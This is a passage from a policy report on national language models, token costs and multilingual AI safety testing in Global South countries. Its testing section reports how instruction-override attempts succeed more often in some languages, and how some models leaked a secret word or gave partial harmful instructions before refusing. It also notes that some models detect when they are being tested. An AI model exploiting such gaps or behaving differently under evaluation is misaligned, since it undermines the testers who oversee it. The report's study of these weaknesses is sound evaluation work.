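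*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) uses such ratios to estimate costs. A chat service with a million queries a month on GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is probably too high, because Somide counts tokens per word and assumes that the same meaning takes the same number of words in both languages, while Amharic usually needs fewer. The ratio for whole sentences gives an Amharic bill nearer $1.1 million, which is still a lot for a service in Ethiopia. African customers also pay in dollars, and by Somide's figures the dollar's price in Nigerian naira rose by about half between January 2024 and June 2026.

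Open-weight models are free to download, but the gap between the number of tokens they need for English and for other languages can be larger. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short texts that help beginners with programming. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with the tokenizers of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A school that runs an open model offline avoids paying OpenAI, but the extra tokens take more memory and make students wait longer for answers. The sample is small, and both open models are fairly old.

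Newer tokenizers can be much better. Somide's ratio for Amharic falls from 7.36 with GPT-5 to 2.47 with Google's open-weight Gemma 4. For an Ethiopian ministry worried mainly about cost, switching foreign suppliers would do more than many national projects could. Switching would not help users of N'Ko, a script for several West African languages, because it needs nearly nine times as many tokens per word as English with all four tokenizers for which Somide calculated costs.

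Token costs don't explain all the regional projects. The Spanish version of OpenAI's greeting takes 26 tokens, two more than the English one. Latin American governments have other reasons to want their own model, such as cultural knowledge and skills.

### Two ways to build a model

A developer can train a model from scratch, starting from random numbers, or take an open-weight model and continue its training on new text. The difference in cost is enormous. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed is

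C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

A government that continues training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹), or about 9.6 × 10²¹ operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's frontier model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 50,000 times as many. Training the same small model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, would take 75 times as many operations as the government's run, which is still far below the frontier but beyond most science ministries' budgets.

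Training a model from scratch gives a government control over the tokenizer, the data and the licence. But it takes trillions of tokens of text, which no low-resource language has, so even a model made in Lagos or Jakarta would have to learn mostly from English and other large languages. A government can instead train an existing model further, starting with its general knowledge and its ability to reason and write code. The new model also inherits the old one's faults, and it may lose some abilities if the new text is too narrow.

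The second route has become cheap, as Singapore's latest models show. *SEA-LION-v4.8* describes further training of two Nemotron models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. Both use only a tenth of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula is 3 billion and 12 billion. The developers trained the smaller model on 150 billion new tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion, which took roughly 2.7 × 10²¹ and 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. They used 32 Nvidia chips for 114 hours and 187 hours respectively. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, which is my assumption, the two runs would cost less than $30,000 in total. Salaries, data collection, failed attempts and later fine-tuning would cost much more, and Nvidia had already paid for the original training.

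The developers kept Nvidia's tokenizer because changing it would have meant changing parts of the trained model as well. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. A Cambodian user may therefore get a more capable model that costs more to run. According to the report, adding more training text may bring diminishing returns in such languages.

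Churchill and Skiena propose a partial fix that adds tokens for single characters missing from the original list, without retraining the model. In tests with a small Llama model and 12 languages, the model's internal representation of a sentence often stayed similar. They did not show that its answers were equally good, so the idea is promising but unproven for a ministry with little money.

### Six projects

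| Project | Main funders and developers | Main languages | Starting point | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 | AI Singapore (a national programme), with Nvidia | Languages of Southeast Asia, including Indonesian, Thai and Burmese | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 120 billion parameters |
| Latam-GPT | CENIA, with Chile's science ministry, the development bank CAF and Amazon | Spanish and Portuguese | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 70 billion |
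| N-ATLAS | Nigeria's communications ministry and the company Awarri | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English | Meta's Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| Sarvam | The Indian company Sarvam, with chips subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission | 22 Indian languages and English | From scratch | 105 billion |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi | English and Arabic, among others | From scratch | 180 billion |
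| K-EXAONE | LG, in a South Korean government programme | Korean and English, among others | From scratch | 236 billion |

India, the UAE and South Korea, which trained models from scratch, have large companies, plenty of capital or a big home market. Singapore is also rich but chose to adapt foreign models, so money doesn't fully explain the difference. Its first SEA-LION models, in 2023, were small ones that AI Singapore trained from scratch. *OpenSeal* (2026) records that later versions used models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. The current version uses Nvidia's. Changing the base model so often keeps Singapore from depending on any one supplier, though it still needs someone else to release a good model.

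#### SEA-LION

SEA-LION stands for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. Nearly all the affiliations listed in *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) are with AI Singapore at the National University of Singapore, but the project covers far more than Singapore's own needs. Most models already work well in English and Chinese, two of the country's four official languages, and relatively few people there speak Burmese or Lao, which SEA-LION also covers. The government probably cares about regional standing and hopes that companies in larger neighbouring countries will build on Singapore's work. Two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, have used SEA-LION models as a starting point for their own model, Sahabat-AI.

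The latest version performs much better than the Nvidia model it is based on. The figures below are for the 120-billion-parameter model, on the same test as before.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
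| Average of the seven | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The weakest languages gained most, which suits a project meant to serve neglected languages, but a Burmese score of 31 is still poor. The smaller model scored only 11 in Burmese and zero on the questions about Burmese culture. AI Singapore tested its own models on a benchmark it created, SEA-HELM, but it published its methods and keeps a public ranking, which makes the results easier to trust. The comparison covers only Nvidia's models, so it doesn't show whether a Thai ministry would get better answers from ChatGPT.

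#### Latam-GPT

Chile's government launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, after CENIA had worked on it for about three years. AP counted more than 30 institutions in the project, from eight countries, while La Tercera reported 60 from 15. The countries include Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay. The developers gathered more than eight terabytes of data from partners in the region and added synthetic text (written by other models) on under-represented subjects.

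Latam-GPT is built on Llama 3.1, according to La Tercera, although the same article says the model learned from Latin American information from the start. El Español reported that the Latin American material came later, in further training on 300 billion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that training takes about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fiftieth of what Meta had already used to train the base model. According to La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026), Amazon's cloud business said it had helped cut the training time from 25 days to nine. Geo News' *Chile launches Latam-GPT as Latin American AI to combat US-centric bias* put the budget at $550,000. That is small for a model of this size but seems sufficient, since nine days on about 400 modern chips would be enough for the training and might cost about half that amount.

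Durán said that Latam-GPT is weaker than other models at complex reasoning but answers questions about Latin America more accurately and makes up less. Nobody independent seems to have confirmed this. Karmim and colleagues left the row for Latam-GPT blank in their March 2026 results, promising figures after the official release. Their scores for PatagonIA suggest that regional specialisation may bring little advantage. On Latin American questions in Spanish, it did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini and slightly worse than Mistral-medium, neither of which specialises in the region.

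The government changed a month after Latam-GPT's launch, when President Gabriel Boric, who had championed the project, left office. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile's science ministry, supported by the American export programme, to bring AI into public administration and train civil servants. Latam-GPT's developers also intended it for public administration. A ministry can sensibly use both, but if civil servants learn to do their work with ChatGPT, few of them may use Latam-GPT.

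#### Nigeria, India, the UAE and South Korea

Nigeria's government presented N-ATLAS in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York. It is the smallest of the six models and the most likely to run on hardware that a Nigerian start-up can afford. Its languages have well over 100 million speakers between them, but little digital text. A language can use a familiar alphabet and still need many tokens. Yoruba is written in Latin letters with tone marks, and Roy and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.37 for it with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the highest of their five languages. They checked the Yoruba translations only lightly, so that figure is rough.

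The IndiaAI Mission lent Sarvam about 4,000 Nvidia chips for six months, and the company presented its two new models at the New Delhi summit. Sarvam had earlier adapted a French open-weight model, which led some Indian critics to question how sovereign the result was. Training the new models from scratch addressed that criticism, though Sarvam used American chips to do it. The summit gave Sarvam an audience it could not have bought and let the Indian government show that its subsidies had produced something.

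Falcon is the oldest of the projects that trained models from scratch. Its 180-billion-parameter version was released in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley Park summit, and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, this training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 30 times as many as Latam-GPT's further training. The first large Falcon model was mainly for English and other European languages, and Arabic versions came later. This order suggests that Abu Dhabi initially cared more about standing and industry than about service in Arabic.

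South Korea has had the strictest rules on what counts as a national model. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national models and told them to train from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped two, including Naver, the country's biggest internet company, whose model used a ready-made component from Alibaba to process images. The ministry wanted South Korean companies to be able to make every important part themselves, a requirement that SEA-LION, Latam-GPT and N-ATLAS would all have failed.

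### What these governments want from the summits

Model projects give governments a direct interest in four subjects that come up at summits.

Chile, Nigeria and Singapore could not have built their current models if Meta and Nvidia had kept their model weights private. Many safety researchers worry about open release because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Strict limits on open release would protect these countries from some misuse but also deprive them of the models they build on.

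The two interests are easier to reconcile if rules apply only above a certain level of compute. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters took about 6 × 10²⁴, and Latam-GPT's further training adds only 2% to this. Governments at a summit could therefore ask for demanding tests of frontier models without affecting the ones Chile uses. The compromise gets harder as regional developers want better base models, which will eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

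The summit texts have moved towards openness without making commitments. The Paris statement mentioned open models, and Research ICT Africa lists open-source and accessible AI among the themes of the New Delhi declaration. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which came out of an expert workshop, had proposed that signatories commit to open-weight models, culturally representative datasets and responsible licensing, and named N-ATLAS as an example. The declaration offered only a voluntary charter on affordable access. The proposal shows that the idea was circulating before the summit, but because it came from researchers, it does not show which governments pressed for it.

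Governments can easily explain requests for compute when their country has a model to train, and even small sums would help. The Paris summit produced $400 million for Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, according to Research ICT Africa. That is about 700 times the reported budget of Latam-GPT.

Governments want more text to exist in their languages, but they don't want foreign companies to take it for free. Research ICT Africa proposes that local-language broadcasters and community archives set up and control an exchange that would supply data to African developers. In New Delhi, the frontier companies promised to work on datasets for under-represented languages, which could serve the same users at much lower cost to governments. But this could also leave the companies with the best collections of Hausa or Tamil text, and make N-ATLAS or Sarvam harder to justify.

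A model that anyone can download may still come with licence conditions. Meta's licence for the image-processing models in Llama 3.2, for example, did not grant rights to companies based in the EU. If a company can exclude the whole EU from one model, officials in a smaller market such as Chile have reason to check the terms of the next. The UAE first released a large Falcon model with a 10% royalty on commercial users' larger revenues, then dropped the charge within days. The Oxford workshop suggested patent pools and copyright exceptions to make adaptation cheaper, along with protection for traditional knowledge. The exceptions can conflict with that protection, because one that helps Nigerian developers use Nigerian recordings would also help American developers use them.

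**Shared tests.** A government that has spent money on a model wants to know whether it works, and would like others to accept the result. Tests cost much less than models. For SEA-HELM, native speakers helped to plan and write the questions, and the developers ran each model eight times to reduce the effect of chance. A country with no data centre can contribute speakers and questions. The tests can also show where foreign models fail, including when their safeguards fail in a local language, which gives a delegation something specific to complain about. I expect agreement to be easier here than on the other three subjects, because it doesn't require companies to give up their weights or governments to spend much.

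India shows the most direct link between a model project and a negotiating position. It paid for chips for Sarvam, hosted a summit whose declaration was the first in the series to mention sovereignty, and later told the UN that each nation has a right to its own models and strategy. Boric made a similar connection at the launch of Latam-GPT, saying "We're at the table — we're not on the menu," according to Geo News. But that was a slogan for a domestic audience, and it isn't evidence of what Chilean diplomats asked for in New Delhi.

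### Do governments with models engage more?

If model projects made governments more interested in the summits, countries with such projects should take part more than countries without them. The table compares nine governments.

| Government | Model project | Part in the summit series | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sarvam and others | Helped to organise Paris, hosted New Delhi | Yes |
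| South Korea | National programme since 2025 | Hosted in 2024; in the institute network | Yes, but it hosted first |
| Singapore | SEA-LION since 2023 | Endorsed at Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi; in the institute network | Yes |
| UAE | Falcon since 2023 | Endorsed the same three texts; will host in 2028 | Yes |
| Chile | Latam-GPT since 2023 | Endorsed the same three texts; presented its model at Paris | Yes |
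| Nigeria | N-ATLAS since 2025 | Endorsed at Bletchley Park and Seoul, missing from the New Delhi list | No |
| China | Several frontier developers | Endorsed in New Delhi but barely took part | No |
| Kenya | No comparable state-backed model | Endorsed the same three texts; in the institute network | No |
| Barbados | None | Missing from those three lists; held its own safety summit | Partly |

Five of the nine cases fit, but this is weak evidence because I chose them from governments that already feature in accounts of the summits. I could easily have missed a country that has a model but no interest in summits. Wealth is a more serious problem. India, South Korea, Singapore and the UAE all have many engineers, capable ministries and money for travel, and would probably have attended without any models. Kenya has much less of all three and still takes part in almost everything.

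The dates also don't show whether the summits encouraged governments to back language models or the reverse. South Korea hosted a summit in May 2024 and chose its national model teams the following year, so hosting may have helped the science ministry argue for the models. Chile's project began in early 2023, before the first summit at Bletchley Park, so that summit can't have inspired it, but the Paris summit gave it an international audience. In India each probably helped the other, because the government wanted a model to show at its summit and Sarvam wanted the chips.

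Nigeria is the most informative exception. It is on the first two lists, which predate its national model, N-ATLAS, but not on the list that came after the model. I doubt that the model made the government lose interest, since a late reply or an overworked ministry would explain the missing endorsement just as well. But the case counts against the simple view that building a model makes a government more engaged with the summits.

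The evidence would be stronger if a government had changed its requests after its project started, for example by defending open weights in comments on a draft when it had previously said nothing about them. Such comments are public for the EU but not for Chile or Singapore. Until those are published, the projects are much better evidence of what governments could gain from particular clauses than of why they attend.

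## Safety testing in local languages and the network of institutes

Testing a language model costs far less than building one, so it should suit states such as Kenya. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the institute network ran three joint tests, including one in ten languages. These tests are the best public evidence of how safeguards vary by language and how much influence smaller members have.

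### Why safeguards can fail in other languages

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of such requests with suitable answers, ask people to rate the answers it gives, and adjust it to give answers more like the highly rated ones. Most of this material is in English. The model learns to respond to the meaning of a request rather than its exact wording, so its refusals carry over to another language if it represents that meaning similarly in both. That is more likely for French, which is common in training text, than for Yoruba.

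Companies often add a filter, a separate model that screens requests and answers, but it also learns mostly from English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites recent research in which such filters became much less accurate when researchers fully adapted the requests to African languages.

A model's poor language skills can also hide safety problems. A model that misreads a dangerous request in Swahili and replies with nonsense has done no harm, but a later version with better Swahili might give a useful answer. Misreading can also be dangerous. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example in New Delhi, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Speakers of some African languages say that a pregnant woman's waters have broken with a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water".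 A health chatbot that took this literally could miss an emergency.

### A small test in six languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's small open-weight models, on 75 harmful requests machine-translated into five languages. Another small model labelled each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
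| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |

The model did worse in all five languages than in English, but by at most eight answers, which is too few to rank the five. Its true failure rate in English could still be a few per cent, even though it had no failures in 75 attempts. The automated labels are another weakness, because automated graders also make mistakes in other languages.

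The gap matters to more people than Meta's direct users because Nigeria built N-ATLAS on a model of the same size and family. Further training in Yoruba may have strengthened or weakened the original safeguards, and only a separate test could show which.

### The joint multilingual test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes ran the multilingual test they finished in February 2025. Singapore led the exercise, with Japan as co-leader, and institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part.

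The institutes ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They wanted a mix of high- and low-resource languages and needed staff who spoke them fluently. Vij and colleagues don't say who made the final choice, but the need for fluent staff meant that the network's membership largely determined it. Kenya backed Swahili, but no institute was there to propose Amharic or Hausa, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Telugu is an exception, since India is not a member.

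The 699 test prompts came from three existing collections, made by Meta, the industry consortium MLCommons and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. They covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. The institutes translated them, partly by hand and partly by machine, to produce more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the results.

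Accurate wording was not always enough, because whether an answer was harmful could depend on a country's laws. One of the prompts testing whether a model would help someone infringe copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in all ten languages with its own testing software, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing set-ups. The models appear only as A and B in the published results, so a ministry can't use those results to choose between them.

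A third language model and native speakers at the institutes both graded each answer on whether it was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Where their grades differed, the human grade counted.

#### How well the safeguards held

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Safeguards were strongest on intellectual property and weakest against attempts to override the model's instructions. When tested against such attempts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

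Japan's institute measured this weakness more closely in two models. Attempts to override instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Japanese is hardly a low-resource language, so having plenty of text in a language doesn't guarantee strong safeguards in it.

Models sometimes scored higher in other languages than in English. On privacy, the highest-scoring other language beat English by about 8 percentage points with Model A and 14 with Model B. Some differences were tiny, though. On one set of Japanese questions, a model scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer out of 48.

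In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry choosing a model would probably learn more from comparing candidates in Swahili than from any safety score in English. The Kenyan team found answers that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the question or gave part of a harmful instruction before refusing. Some answers contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself.

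Neither model was at the frontier even in 2025, and most languages had only a few graders and a single run. Current models may have smaller or different gaps.

#### How far the graders agreed

| Language | Disagreement between automated and human graders |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

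An overall rate like this can make an automated grader look better than it is, because most answers are harmless and easy to grade. Japan's institute published a fuller breakdown of 800 answers in Japanese. Human graders judged 111 of them unacceptable, but the automated grader had passed 59 of those. It missed more than half of the unacceptable answers, even though it disagreed with the human graders on only 7% of all answers. It never rejected an answer that they accepted, so the answers it flagged were worth reviewing.

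The automated grader erred most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The true rate of disagreement between human and automated graders may also be higher than the published rates, because the humans could see the automated verdicts while grading. Japan's institute suggested hiding the verdicts in future.

The institutes' next test, in July 2025, examined AI agents in English and eight other languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), it used two automated graders to better gauge their reliability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that these graders disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader. The worst results in most risk categories were for Telugu, Hindi and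 Swahili. Swahili had been among the better languages in the earlier test, so an automated grader that works for chatbot answers may not work for agents, and for now a government that wants reliable results in Swahili has to pay Swahili speakers to do the grading.

### What four institutes contribute and receive

Adan and colleagues read the published reports of all three joint tests and recorded what each institute did. The table draws on their records. Its last column is inferred from these roles, because the institutes have not published what they hoped to gain.

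| Institute | Main contributions | Ran models itself? | Likely gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led part of every test; ran the main tests; wrote the grading guides; led the analysis | Yes, in all three | Control over methods, and wider use of Moonshot |
| Japan | Co-led the multilingual test; translated one set of prompts into ten languages; graded Japanese | Yes, in the multilingual test | A Japanese set of prompts in international use; detailed evidence on Japanese |
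| South Korea | Translated and graded Korean; tried different settings and model sizes in the agent test | Yes, in the agent test | Evidence on Korean; practice in testing agents |
| Kenya | Graded and analysed Swahili; wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test | No record of it | Evidence on Swahili; co-authorship; a way to put Kenyan risks into a shared test |

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers and models it runs on. Kenya gained some control over design between the multilingual test and the agent test. Kenya and France were the only non-leading institutes to write new tasks for the agent test. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method.

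Poverty can't fully explain this division of work, because Canada has no recorded runs either. An institute may prefer to specialise in languages and let Singapore handle the software. The published records don't show whether Kenya chose its role, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

### The network's membership and new name

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have none. India and Brazil therefore play a smaller part in this work than Kenya, despite their much larger markets.

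In December 2025 the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British officials said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the need to keep up with the technology. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the change probably also made the network easier for Washington to support.

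The work has changed as well. In February 2026 the network published practices its members agree on for automated tests, along with a list of open questions (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* was the American announcement). In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first full guidance document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises independent testers on:

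- setting the aim of a test and choosing suitable questions;
- making results from different testers comparable;
- getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a test doesn't underestimate it;
- keeping records and finding faults in the test itself.

Members planned to work on agents next. Singapore, Canada and France each published an article alongside the guidance. The French article covers what to test first when staff, compute and access are short, so it deals with Kenya's situation more directly than anything else in the collection.

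Adan and colleagues searched until October 2026 and found no joint test published after the one in July 2025. If the network has moved from shared tests to written guidance, Kenya may be worse off, because a joint test in Swahili needs Kenyans, while any well-staffed institute can write a general guide to good testing.

### Whether Kenya has a working institute

Kenya joined the network at its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, where Philip Thigo, its special envoy on technology, represented the country (Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). President William Ruto had created Thigo's post that March. The journal InterMEDIA describes Kenya's rise in AI diplomacy since then as a deliberate strategy, and joining the network fits that description.

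Sources differ on whether Kenya already has an AI safety institute. The Swahili section of the multilingual report carries the name "Kenya AISI", and four Kenyans are among the report's contributors. Adan and colleagues credit Kenya with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record of the institute having its own compute. The national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, would "potentially" develop an institute, according to *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

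This is odd because the Kenyan team had already finished its work on the multilingual test by March 2025. Most likely, a small group of officials and researchers does the testing under the institute's name, without a separate organisation behind it. Vij and colleagues describe the participants as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", which could include such a group. The institute appears to have no public founding law or website. So Kenya has a team that does useful work, but not an institute comparable to those of Singapore or the UK.

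Kenya is also still building the rest of its AI administration. In June 2026 the government set up a permanent Cabinet committee on AI (CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). Its AI policy was still a draft when officials discussed it at Daystar University that year (The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). Kenya's diplomacy has moved faster. By September it was working with Australia, the UK and others on a declaration about AI safety, with a particular interest in protecting children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*. Kenya has also joined WAICO, so it is not relying only on the network of institutes.

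### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Most governments in the Global South have neither an institute nor a seat in the institute network. On 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to fill part of the gap. The founders were Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps.

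These are research and civil society organisations, not governments. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon, and that local organisations see failures in clinics and schools that laboratory tests miss. She announced five projects for the following year:

- tests of AI in several languages;
- a classification of the ways AI harms women, to support reports of incidents;
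- guidelines for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs;
- an assessment of AI tools for health workers.

The Indian government supported the launch. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said the scientific reports prepared for the summits identify risks, but countries also need tools to detect and address them. He hoped the new network would help check whether companies keep the promises they made in New Delhi about usage data and multilingual tests. This is a sensible use for the network, since nobody else is responsible for checking, but the companies do not have to cooperate.

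Digital Watch also recorded doubts. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful work with local communities could extend to thousands of languages and remain affordable. Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and the research community Masakhane works on about 50 of them. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, worried that several safety networks starting at once might compete. Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant said that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

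Thigo called the network "timely but also late" and said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". By that description, Kenya's exclusion is less unusual, because most of the network's other nine members also lack control over frontier developers, though they have more money to test what those developers release.

### Nominating experts to the International AI Safety Report

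A government can also influence the scientific evidence without doing any testing. It can nominate an expert to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, the study begun at Bletchley Park. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts for the January 2025 edition. Governments don't seem to share a procedure for choosing nominees, so one may send an official and another an independent professor.

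Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A nominee can point out missing evidence about, say, Swahili, but can't block a finding the way a diplomat can block a sentence in a declaration. This protects the science and limits what a government gains by nominating someone. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

The report may be more useful to Kenya at home. Its lead writer, Carina Prunkl, presented the 2026 edition at Daystar University to officials who were preparing the national AI policy. The report also found that some models can now detect when they are being tested, so all the tests described here could miss dangerous abilities.

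### Does testing bring more influence than declarations?

Kenya's contribution is much easier to find in the joint tests than in the summit declarations it endorsed. For the agent test, it wrote ten tasks about frauds it considers important. The multilingual test would probably not have covered Swahili without Kenya's team.

This influence depends on having something the larger institutes lack. Kenya has Swahili, a language with tens of millions of speakers, and people trained to assess AI in it. It may be able to use that advantage only once, because Singapore has published the datasets from the multilingual test and anyone can now run the Swahili questions. Publication also lets Kenya repeat the test without asking for permission.

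Staffing is a tighter limit. Each of the later tests had four co-authors from Kenya and twelve from Singapore, and the agent test had fourteen from Australia. Compute is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for small models. The six-language test of Llama 3.1 took about two hours on a consumer computer. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects. The two most independent were a speech-recognition study in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of processor time, and a South African study that ran on university machines and paid cloud services.

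Most of the best frontier models, however, are available only through their developers' services. Masakhane's researchers tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in six African languages using free credits that OpenAI provided and could have withdrawn. Several of their co-authors worked for OpenAI. None of the twelve projects had documented access to a model before its release. Their findings could help a ministry choose a product, but came too late to affect the developer's decision to release it.

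Kenya was not included in the Bletchley Park agreement on testing before release, so it has to approach developers itself. In September 2026 it signed a joint declaration with Anthropic that covers safety and evaluation. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports no funding, compute, tools or timetable. The declaration may lead to access later, but for now it is much like a summit text signed with a single company.

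Liz Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, questions whether testing models is the right priority. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that many harms in Africa come from how institutions use AI, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. A model could pass every frontier test and still cause these harms. Testing models is still useful, since one of her own examples is a medical translator that fails in a language nobody had tested. But her argument also points to work that governments can do without a developer's consent. For example, Kenya can examine how its own welfare office uses a system and refuse to buy one that fails in Swahili.

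Other African governments want more control over testing. In October 2026 Eswatini launched a standards centre, partly to reduce dependence on outside assessments (Omelo, in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). A single country's centre will have little effect on a frontier developer, but it could help local businesses avoid bad products.

Technical work therefore gives a small state more influence over what testers look for than a declaration does, but hardly any more over which models companies release. Velasco and colleagues proposed regular contact between the summits and the institute network, which could help by giving Kenya a way to bring evidence to a core group of governments that it probably couldn't join. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to lead at least one part of it, run models directly and keep using the tools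 afterwards. As long as the tests use open-weight models, the institutes could agree to all of this without asking any developer.

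## Why some governments stay away or hold back

If about 118 countries attended the New Delhi summit, roughly 75 of the UN's 193 members did not, and more than 100 have not endorsed its declaration. Some of these governments chose to stay out, but others had no choice, so absence alone is poor evidence of a government's motives.

### Four kinds of absence

India did not invite Pakistan to the New Delhi summit. Punjab Kesari's *दिल्ली में सजेगा दुनिया का सबसे बड़ा AI महाकुंभ* (2026) reported two days before the opening that there was no official reason. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that India wanted to work with countries that shared its idea of safe, human-centred AI. The four-day armed conflict between the two countries in May 2025 is a more likely explanation. Other governments were probably left out too, since News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026)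 put the number of invited countries at just over a hundred. The headline of The Times of India's *Delhi Declaration* named Pakistan as missing from the signatories, which readers could easily have mistaken for a refusal to sign.

**Unable to attend.** No government seems to have said publicly that cost or a lack of staff kept it away from a summit, and few would want to. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young campaigners, mostly from the Global South, lists a lack of capacity among the possible reasons for absence but doesn't name a country. The nearest documented case is China, which has enough officials to attend but had a thin presence in New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* attributes this to the overlap with Chinese New Year.

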